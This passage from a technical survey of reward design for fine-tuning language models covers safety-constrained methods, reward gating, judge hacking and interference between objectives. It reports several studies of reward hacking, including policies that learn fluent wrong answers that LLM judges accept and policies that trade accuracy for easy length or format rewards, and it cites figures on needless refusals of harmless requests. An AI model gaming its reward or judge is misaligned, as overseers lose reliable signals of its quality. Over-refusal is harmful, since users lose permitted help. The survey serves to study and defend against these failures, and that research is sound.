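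Full dominance would still not protect each prompt, because RAD pools the responses to all prompts. Suppose the reference policy's answers to two prompts have costs of 1 and 5, and the trained policy's answers have costs of 4 and 0. When sorted, the costs fall at both ranks, from 1 and 5 to 0 and 4, but the answer to the first prompt has become much more harmful. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that measures the worst responses to each prompt separately, using reward instead of cost.

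### Cost model errors and unfamiliar prompts

All three methods rely on a learned cost model. If that model gives a harmful response a cost of −3, RePO treats the response as safe, HC-RLHF's test counts it as evidence of safety, and RAD may count it as an improvement. Adding test prompts makes the estimate of average cost more precise but doesn't correct these errors. HC-RLHF and RAD also use cost models trained without safety labels, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning.

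The results also depend on the mix of prompts. In the example, one prompt in ten gets a harmful answer. If that share rose above one in nine, the average cost would exceed zero even with the same policy. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and that users may reword them to avoid detection.

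LARA, a later method by Chittepu and colleagues for choosing among a fixed model's responses, depends on a sample of prompts in the same way. They suggest resampling those prompts many times, computing a multiplier each time, and using one of the higher values. This accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for kinds of prompts missing from it.

### The price of stricter limits

A stricter condition does not always reduce helpfulness. RePO raised the average reward of both models while Safe RLHF lowered it, perhaps because RePO stops rewarding extra caution once a response is safe. By contrast, HC-RLHF's margin requires a lower average cost, which the policy can reach by making safe answers more cautious as well as by correcting harmful ones.

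Too large a penalty can reduce helpfulness with little gain in safety. With LARA on Llama-3.2-3B, raising the multiplier from its calculated value of 0.6 to 2.0 made the selected responses less helpful and only slightly less harmful. RAD's CVaR version also traded some helpfulness for less harm in the worst cases.

Average rewards and win rates can hide refusals of harmless requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) report that safety training often increases such refusals. For example, SafeDPO refused many more harmless prompts on XSTest than Safe RLHF did. RePO, HC-RLHF and RAD would need a similar test to show whether their stricter conditions also increase refusals of harmless prompts.

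## What if one reward must be earned before another counts?

RePO penalizes each harmful response, but a large enough helpfulness reward can still outweigh the penalty. A gate prevents this by counting one reward only if another meets a condition. In the earlier example of compensation, a polished wrong answer beat a plain correct one by 0.65 to 0.55. If style counted only when correctness was at least 0.6, the wrong answer's total would drop to 0.20.

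A constraint on an average depends on many responses, so training has to learn a multiplier that tracks the average. A gate depends only on a single response, so there is no multiplier to learn or to oscillate. But with a gate, the developer can't set how often the condition holds. A constraint can require correct answers 90 percent of the time, whereas a gate only gives correct answers a higher reward, and the success rate depends on training.

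### Switching between two scores

Meta trained the chat version of *Llama 2* (2023) with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, each giving a score between 0 and 1. The PPO reward used one score at a time:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. The reward was the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it was the helpfulness score. In Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses below the 0.15 cut-off were unsafe, but the cut-off caught only 55 percent of the unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, the other 45 percent would have been rewarded for helpfulness alone.

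Meta then rescaled the result by applying the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which undoes the logistic function that had mapped each score to between 0 and 1. It also whitened the scores, which usually means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Meta found that these steps made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

The switch makes the reward jump at the cut-off. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90. Its reward is 0.14 (−1.8 after the logit) if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.90 (2.2 after the logit) if its safety score is 0.16. A difference of 0.02 in the safety score, which could easily be noise, therefore changes the reward after the logit by 4 units. Raising the safety score from 0.16 to 0.99 doesn't change the reward at all.

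For an unhelpful response, the reward falls when the safety score rises past the cut-off. If the helpfulness score is 0.05, the reward falls from −1.8 to −2.9, so training favors the version with the worse safety score. The rule works as intended only when the helpfulness score is above the cut-off.

This design still gives the policy useful feedback below the cut-off, because the safety score itself becomes the reward. Raising that score from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the reward by about 0.7 before whitening. Gates that give every failing response a reward of zero don't provide this feedback.

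### Judges that pass or fail each response

Other researchers at Meta extended gating to many conditions at once. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, introduced Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which maximizes a reward model's score while requiring every response to meet every constraint. Judges decide whether a response complies:

| Judge | How it works | What a response must do |
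|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Fixed rules | Match the known answer or pass unit tests |
| Precise instructions | Fixed rules | Obey checkable requests, such as a set number of paragraphs |
| Factual accuracy | Llama 3 70B | Not contradict a collection of verified facts |
| False refusal | Fine-tuned language model | Not refuse a harmless request |
| Safety | LlamaGuard2, a safety classifier | Not break a set of safety standards |

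CGPO sorts prompts into five tasks: general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, user engagement, and harmful requests. Each task has its own selection of judges and training settings. The first three tasks share a reward model for helpfulness, while engagement and harmful requests each have a separate one, so the scoring of a mathematics answer never trades correctness against a safety score. Training then adds the tasks' gradients together using weights that the developer fixes in advance, so the balance between tasks still depends on those weights.

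Xu and colleagues tested three ways of using the judges' verdicts. Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) first gives each response the reward

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a baseline response to the same prompt, taken from existing data or generated by the initial model. This is the same sigmoid that Fu and colleagues later used to limit overoptimization. It estimates the probability that $y$ is better than the baseline, which makes rewards comparable across prompts.

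CRPG then multiplies the reward by

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}}\right)$$

which shrinks it as the response becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy, and reaches zero at the limit $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$. Finally, it subtracts the batch average and raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to the result. The following example has a batch of four responses:

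| Response | Score above baseline | After the sigmoid | Passes the judges? | Share of KL limit used | Final reward | Minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.88 | Yes | 50% | 0.44 | +0.14 |
| B | 0 | 0.50 | Yes | 0% | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| C | −1 | 0.27 | Yes | 0% | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| D | 3 | 0.95 | No | 0% | 0 | −0.30 |

The reward model gives D the highest score, but the update pushes D down the most. With this gate, no reward model score can lift a response that fails the judges' criteria above one that passes them and stays within the KL limit.

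Giving every failing response zero reward also removes any distinction between them. A solution with one slip in the last line gets the same reward as nonsense. If a policy solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success to learn from. Success becomes rarer as more judges must pass each response. For example, five independent judges that each pass 80 percent of responses would unanimously pass only 33 percent.

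The other two optimizers also depend on finding a response that passes. Constrained Online DPO (CODPO) pairs the best passing response with the worst failing one and trains the policy to prefer the first. If every response to a prompt fails, it can skip that prompt. Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) trains on the best passing response. If none passes, it can use the baseline response, as long as the baseline passes.

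Xu and colleagues probably made successes more common by sampling more responses per prompt on tasks with precise judges and by starting from a model already trained with 3,000 steps of DPO. Starting from that model gave better results than starting from the fine-tuned model on every benchmark they tracked except GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They credit the improvement to better use of the preference data.

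### What the judges prevented

The comparison used Llama 3 70B. The PPO baseline started from the same DPO-trained model as CGPO, but it had no judges and used one reward model trained on all the preference data. The DPO baseline continued the initial DPO training to 14,000 steps. All figures are percentages.

| Test | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
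| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| Coding, no examples (HumanEval) | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| Coding, four examples (HumanEval) | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| Harmful responses | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The PPO-trained model's scores on two coding tests fell to 0.6 percent on HumanEval and 0.2 percent on MBPP when the prompt contained no worked examples. With four examples, it solved 66 and 62 percent of the problems, so it could still program. It had apparently stopped giving usable answers unless it had examples to follow. Xu and colleagues describe this as severe reward hacking.

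They then ran CRPG without judges, changing nothing else. Its scores on coding without examples began to decline in a similar way after about 180 steps, and it improved less in mathematics. This is the clearest evidence that the judges prevented the collapse.

The comparison with PPO is harder to interpret because CGPO used correct answers, unit tests, three specialized reward models and separate settings for each task, while the PPO baseline used none of these. Xu and colleagues also did not try adding the judges' verdicts to the reward with fixed weights. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information, and an ordinary sum might have produced part of it.

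CRPG gave more harmful responses than either baseline, and CRRAFT scored lower than both baselines on MBPP with four examples, although Xu and colleagues state that the two methods beat both baselines on every benchmark. The three optimizers used the same judges but differed greatly in their balance between harmful responses and needless refusals.

### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compared a gate with the simpler remedy of lowering a reward's weight. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics with two rewards. One was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward is much easier to earn. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy earned almost all of it within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

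The gated version granted the length reward only to correct answers:

| Response | Plain sum | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

When the rewards for correctness and length are simply added, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. Lowering the weight on length to 0.5 halves the reward for the short wrong answer. But the researchers found that weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the pressure to be brief.

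Questions that the policy cannot solve may explain part of this. When every response in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only in their length term, so GRPO's standardization cancels that term's weight, just as it can cancel a multiplier. With the gate, every response in such a group earns zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question and is no longer trained to give shorter wrong answers.

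Liu and colleagues tested the gate with GRPO and with GDPO, their variant that standardizes each reward separately before adding the rewards together. The first two results columns are averages of the reported figures for five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens | Correct on AIME | Over 4,000 tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
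| GRPO, plain sum | 68.3% | 0.9% | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 68.3% | 10.7% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 68.9% | 0.2% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 70.3% | 4.9% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, the gate allowed longer responses but did not raise average accuracy. With GDPO, it raised average accuracy by 1.4 points and still kept 95 percent of responses within the limit. Much of that gain came from AIME, which has only 30 problems, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

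The gate also made the weights work better. Once only correct answers could earn the length reward, lowering its weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses with both algorithms. A developer could therefore use the gate to choose which reward must be earned first and the weight to adjust how much the second one matters.

### Gates without a sharp edge

A reward can also fall gradually as a response gets worse. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which combine this approach with an ordinary sum. The researchers broke their safety policy into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user's request," and a language model grader estimated the probability that each was true.

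Rules then sorted responses into classes such as ideal, less good and unacceptable. The probability of each class was the product of the probabilities of its requirements, rescaled so that the classes added up to 1. Suppose an ideal refusal must decline the request, avoid judgmental language and contain no forbidden content, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. Their product is 0.84. If the probability of avoiding judgmental language falls to 0.10, the product falls to 0.09. Multiplication works much like a gate because the other two requirements cannot make up for the failure, but the score changes smoothly.

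These probabilities entered the total reward as a weighted sum:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the probability of a statement or class. To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of differing quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For every pair in which the policy ranked response $a$ above response $b$, they minimized

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big)$$

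The loss is zero once $a$ leads by at least 1 point. If the helpfulness model scores forbidden instructions at 3 and a polite refusal at 1, the rules must favor the refusal by at least 3 points. The weights therefore become large enough to overrule the helpfulness score on the examples used to fit them. A response with an even higher helpfulness score could still win during training, so this is not a strict gate.

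Mu and colleagues compared training on this reward with training on helpfulness alone and with training on people's safety ratings. The models were about the size of GPT-4, and researchers from the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
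| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

In a separate test on smaller models, they dropped the helpfulness score on the safety prompts and used only the rules, much as Llama 2 used only the safety score on tagged prompts. Needless refusals rose slightly, so the helpfulness score seems to help even where safety comes first.

OpenAI also used graded penalties in its later *safe-completion* training, introduced in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). This method penalizes unsafe responses in proportion to their severity, so reducing harm raises the reward even if the response is still unsafe. It rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing the user toward a safe alternative.

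OpenAI reports that safe-completion models were safer on *dual-use* prompts, which have both harmless and harmful purposes. Their remaining failures were less severe, and they were substantially more helpful. These results come from controlled experiments and from a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides the reward, so the controlled experiments are better evidence of the reward's effect.

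### Weights that depend on the prompt

The term *gating* also has a looser meaning in machine learning, where a gating network sets how much each of several components counts. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model of this kind, ArmoRM, which scores a response on 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then uses the prompt to assign the qualities weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Safety might receive most of the weight on a dangerous request and very little on a mathematics problem.

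Llama 2's treatment of tagged prompts is the extreme case, because it gives safety a weight of 1. ArmoRM's score for any one prompt is a weighted sum, so a high score on one objective can generally still make up for a low score on another. But the weights depend only on the prompt, so the policy cannot change them by writing a different response.

Most of the 19 scores rose with response length, and nonnegative weights cannot cancel this bias. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing each multiple so that the adjusted score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. They froze the rest of the model and trained the gating network on pairs of responses to give the preferred response in each pair a higher total.

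On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The single-score model it was built from scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many as ArmoRM, scored 89.3. The comparison does not include a model that combines the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so it does not isolate the benefit of the gating network. RewardBench also measures how well ArmoRM ranks existing responses, which is easier than continuing to score accurately while a policy trains to maximize those scores.

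### Pressure on the judge

A gate increases the gain from fooling whatever controls it. Suppose a language model, instead of an answer key, judged correctness in the length experiment. In the plain sum, getting the judge to accept a short wrong answer would raise the reward from 1 to 2. With the gate, it would raise the reward from 0 to 2, doubling the gain.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026) measured how policies exploit such judges. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on GSM8K. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the whole reward was its confidence that the solution was correct. The experiment therefore had no gate, but a gate controlled by the same judge would give the policy the same kind of incentive to exploit it.

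The table shows five of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, before training and after 150 steps. The results come from problems not used in training.

| Policy | Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
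| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy rose by no more than 4 points in any of the 12. When the correct answers supplied the reward, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so its failure to improve was not specific to the judges. But its accuracy stayed near 33 percent in that run, and fell to 2 percent only when a judge supplied the reward.

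The wrong solutions that were accepted were usually fluent and contained an ordinary error. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge accepted this solution with a score of 0.82.

Choosing a better judge reduced the damage. Wang set each judge's cut-off so that it accepted 80 percent of correct answers at the start. Late in training with the smaller policy, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47 percent of wrong answers, up from 16 percent. Llama and OLMo judges of about the same size accepted 76 and 89 percent, respectively. Within each family the larger judge was more robust, but across families size predicted robustness poorly.

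A developer can test this before training by measuring how often a judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one. Judges that did better on this test generally allowed less exploitation. The test also correctly ranked three judges held back for a blind trial, but three are too few to be conclusive because a random ranking would be right one time in six.

These models were small and were trained without a KL penalty, against judges that answered yes or no without first reasoning about the problem. Judges available in late 2026 are far more capable, but greater accuracy does not fully prevent exploitation. Wang cites *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026), which found that models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones.

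Where answer keys or unit tests exist, they are the most direct remedy, because a persuasive explanation does not change the result. For other tasks, Wang mentions training the judge or having it commit to its own answer before reading the policy's, but tested neither. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), training a judge to resist short strings that flip its verdict eliminated sudden rises in false acceptances, but the fluent errors in Wang's experiment are a different problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with judges that reason first got better scores from a stronger judge, but partly because they learned to write adversarial responses.

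Requiring approval from a second judge could also help. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's error rate, while those that had fooled the two larger ones raised it by 7 to 36 percent of the maximum possible increase. But the policy had not trained against the Llama judge, and one that trained against both might learn to fool both. Requiring both approvals also rejects more correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 80 percent of correct answers, only 64 percent pass both, so the policy has fewer successes to learn from.

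## How do rewards interfere with one another?

All the component rewards in a composite train the same policy, so a change that raises one can lower another. *Interference* means that one objective gets worse during joint training while another improves. The effect depends on how the rewards are related:

- *Correlated rewards* rise and fall together. They may repeat one signal, as two reward models trained on the same preferences do, or share an error, such as scoring long answers too highly.
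- *Conflicting rewards* favor opposite changes. A reward for covering every point in an article conflicts with a reward for leaving out anything extra.
- *Easy rewards* can crowd out hard ones, even when a response could earn both. A policy can learn to write short answers within a few dozen updates, while learning to solve difficult problems takes much longer.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed a joint proxy point for METEOR and intent because the two rewards are correlated. Conflict and crowding out can do more damage than correlation, because the total reward keeps rising while the most important component falls.

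### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derived a rule for which objectives a training step improves. Let $p(y)$ be the current probability of response $y$ to a prompt, and $s(y)$ its combined score. An ideal update maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. With step size $\eta$, the solution has the familiar exponential form:

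$$p_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta s}\big]}$$

For a small step, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to $1 + \eta s$, which gives

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \mathbb{E}[s])\big]$$

Responses that score above average become more likely. Multiplying both sides by an objective $r(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in that objective's average:

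$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r] - \mathbb{E}[r] \approx \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[rs] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[s]\big) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

An objective improves, to first order, if responses with a high combined score also tend to score high on that objective, meaning that the two scores have positive covariance. With many prompts, this covariance is an average over prompts. Lu and Jiang show that a similar result holds for the clipped updates of PPO and GRPO, as long as clipping removes only a small part of the update.

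Their simplest example has two responses. Suppose one is correct but long and untidy, so it earns 1 point for accuracy and nothing else. The other is wrong but earns 1 point for clarity and 1 for brevity. The policy starts by giving the wrong answer 20 percent of the time. If $p$ is the probability of the wrong answer, the covariance of accuracy with the total is

$$p(1-p)(1-0)(1-2) = -p(1-p)$$

At the start this is −0.16. With a step size of 0.5, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.08 in the first step, and the exact fall is 0.09.

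| Step | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Average total score | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 1.20 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 29% | 71% | 1.29 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 53% | 47% | 1.53 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 1.97 | −0.03 |

The covariance is close to zero again by step 10 because nearly all the responses are the same. The covariance measures how fast an objective is changing, so a value near zero can mean either that the objective has settled at a good level or that it has collapsed.

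For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into an objective's own variance and its relationship with each of the others:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \ne m} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

The first term, which comes from the reward's own variance, is never negative, but it is small for a hard reward that few responses earn. Suppose 5 percent of responses are correct, half are short, and no correct response is short. Accuracy has a variance of 0.0475, and its covariance with brevity is −0.025. With both weights at 1, the covariance with the total reward is 0.0225 for accuracy and 0.225 for brevity, so brevity improves ten times as fast. Adding a second easy reward with the same weight and the same covariance with accuracy lowers accuracy's covariance with the total to −0.0025, and accuracy starts to fall.

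These values describe the responses the policy gives now. Accuracy and brevity conflict in training if the policy hardly ever writes short correct answers, even though such answers may exist. The sign of these values can change as the policy learns.

### Evidence from joint training

Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a marked answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as a numbered list. Conciseness required a response shorter than the average of all responses so far in training. The table shows the results, averaged over three runs, of training on each reward alone and on all three with equal weights.

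| Rewards used in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.0% | 3.0% | – | 989 |
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 89.3% | 59.7% | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4% | 94.8% | 0.7% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| All three | 35.9% | 99.2% | 96.9% | 113 |

Adding the clarity and conciseness rewards lowered accuracy by almost 18 points. Unstable training explains only part of this drop, since accuracy fell from its peak by 5.9 points when the policy trained on accuracy alone and by 14.1 points in joint training. The conciseness reward is more likely than the clarity reward to have caused the rest. Training on accuracy alone already made 89 percent of responses clear, so the accuracy and clarity rewards largely agree, whereas training on conciseness alone reduced responses to two tokens. The conciseness target also drops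 as responses get shorter, so the policy is continually rewarded for shortening them further.

The same pattern appeared on other tasks. In joint training on XSum, a news summarization dataset, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794. The faithfulness reward measured how much of the summary's wording matched the reference, so a few well-chosen words could score highly. The collapse is therefore partly due to a badly designed reward. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens, and the share that passed their tests fell from 56.5 to 42.4 percent.

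The amount of interference depends strongly on the model. Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective improved while another fell from its peak by more than 15 percent of its range and by more than the usual noise. On MATH-500, 19 of 30 runs met this definition, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. Of these runs, 18 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 67 to 51 percent on Qwen2.5-7B but rose from 31 to 80 percent on Qwen3-8B, whose responses stayed about six times as long.

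Researchers who train one network on several tasks often look for conflict by checking whether the tasks' gradients point in opposite directions. In these experiments, the gradients were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned even in runs where accuracy declined, so this check would not have revealed a conflict.

### Declines that the law does not explain

The covariance matched several of the changes. On GSM8K, accuracy had an average covariance of 0.057 with the total while it was rising and 0.009 after it leveled off. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the total on 42 percent of prompts, far more than the other rewards, and the helpfulness score fell by 0.04. That reward was a word count capped at 150, so it conflicted with conciseness.

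Three larger declines came without this warning, as the covariance was negative on less than 2 percent of prompts in each case. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak, coverage on XSum collapsed, and the pass rate on MBPP dropped. On a safety dataset, a helpfulness reward rose from 0.39 to 0.72 even though its slightly negative average covariance suggested it would fall.

Lu and Jiang say the law missed these declines because it covers a single update and cannot predict where training will end up. This explanation is incomplete. If every step were small and followed the formula, the changes would add up, and a positive average covariance would mean an overall gain. XSum coverage and the MBPP pass rate fell below their starting values despite positive averages, so the actual updates must have differed from the ideal ones. One likely reason is that the formula adjusts the responses to each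 prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Learning to be brief on one prompt can shorten the answers to every other prompt. The declines were also measured on test prompts, while the covariances came from training prompts.

To explain why models differ, Lu and Jiang also analyze training as a whole. Training is more likely to stall at a solution that favors the easy rewards when the policy rarely produces the best response, when that response has a low combined score, or when the gradients from different tokens cancel out. They present this as an explanatory framework because its quantities take too much computation to calculate for a modern language model. An approximate version they tried in training did not help.

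### Different responses with the same total

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) reports a sudden case of crowding out in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy, format and length had equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2.

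Yuan and colleagues trace the problem to different kinds of responses receiving the same total reward. A correct answer that fails on format and length gets 1 point, the same as a wrong answer that is well formatted but too long. A wrong answer that is short and well formatted gets 2 points, more than the correct one. Once such answers fill most groups, GRPO has few correct responses to compare them with, and the policy has little chance to recover.

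Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. With $K$ rewards, the weight on reward $i$ is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

$S_i$ is large when a reward's average is below the average of all the rewards, $V_i$ is large when the reward varies widely relative to its average, and $P_i$ is large when the reward has stopped improving. Suppose 20 percent of responses are correct, 90 percent meet the format and 90 percent meet the length limit, and none of these rates has changed recently. At the default settings, the weights are 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 each for format and length. The short, well-formatted wrong answer now gets 0.27 points, and the correct answer that misses both the format and the length limit gets 2.73.

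The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with equal weights made the model worse at mathematics than it was before training. AMRP reversed this loss, but it scored about 24 points lower on format and 25 lower on length than equal weights did, and its average over the three qualities was also lower, 66.8 against 75.4. Its result is better only for a developer who cares most about accuracy, and such a developer could also give accuracy a larger fixed weight. The unequal weights in the table tested this only modestly, because with weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length, a short, well-formatted wrong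 answer still earns the same reward as a correct answer that fails on both.

On questions that required citations, AMRP improved both correctness and citation quality. With Qwen3-4B, correctness rose from 38.4 with equal weights to 43.7, and citation quality rose from 63.7 to 74.6.

AMRP helped least with correlated rewards. When the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly improve together, AMRP outperformed equal weights by an average of about half a point on a 100-point scale for each of two models. Changing the weights makes little difference when every reward favors nearly the same responses. The test scores also came from ArmoRM, so this experiment could not reveal an error shared by all three scores.

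### Why the easier reward wins

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, proved in October that crowding out can happen even when the policy is already good at the harder task. They studied rules that treat two rewards alike, so that earning only the first counts as much as earning only the second. In their model, a policy chooses between two main strategies. One always earns the easy reward and earns the hard one with probability $c$. The other earns both with probability $c$, and otherwise earns only the hard reward, with probability $\rho$. Under a plain sum, the easy strategy's average reward is higher by

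$$(1 - c)(1 - \rho)$$

This is positive unless $c$ or $\rho$ equals 1. Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9. Aiming for correct answers yields 91 percent accuracy and an average reward of 1.01. Aiming for brevity yields 10 percent accuracy but an average reward of 1.10. Li and colleagues show that in an idealized version of GRPO, the policy converges to the easy strategy from any starting point.

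The result depends on one reward being certain and the other uncertain. This is realistic when the certain reward is for brevity, since any model can write a short answer.

In the experiments, the hard reward was for correctly answering a mathematics problem. The easy reward was for keeping the response under 200 tokens in one test and for giving a negative final answer in the other. Only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative, so the second easy reward imitates a flaw in a grader. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a problem in at least one of four attempts.

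| Training reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with reward for negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Reward only if both conditions hold | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Lagrange multiplier | 22.2% | 9 | 4.0% |
| Correctness as a gate | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

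A nine-token response is too short for anything but a guess. Giving correctness nine times the weight prevented the collapse in one test but not the other. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the same weights also failed on negative answers, and the model solved only 4.0 percent of the problems. When no response in a group is correct, GRPO's standardization again cancels the effect of a low weight.

Rewarding only solutions that were both correct and short also failed. A long correct solution earns nothing under this rule, so training does not favor it over a guess. The version with a Lagrange multiplier is weaker evidence against constraints because it combined the rewards before standardizing them, an order that Girgis and colleagues had found distorts the multipliers.

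The successful method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), uses the reward

$$R = R_{\text{anchor}}\,\frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

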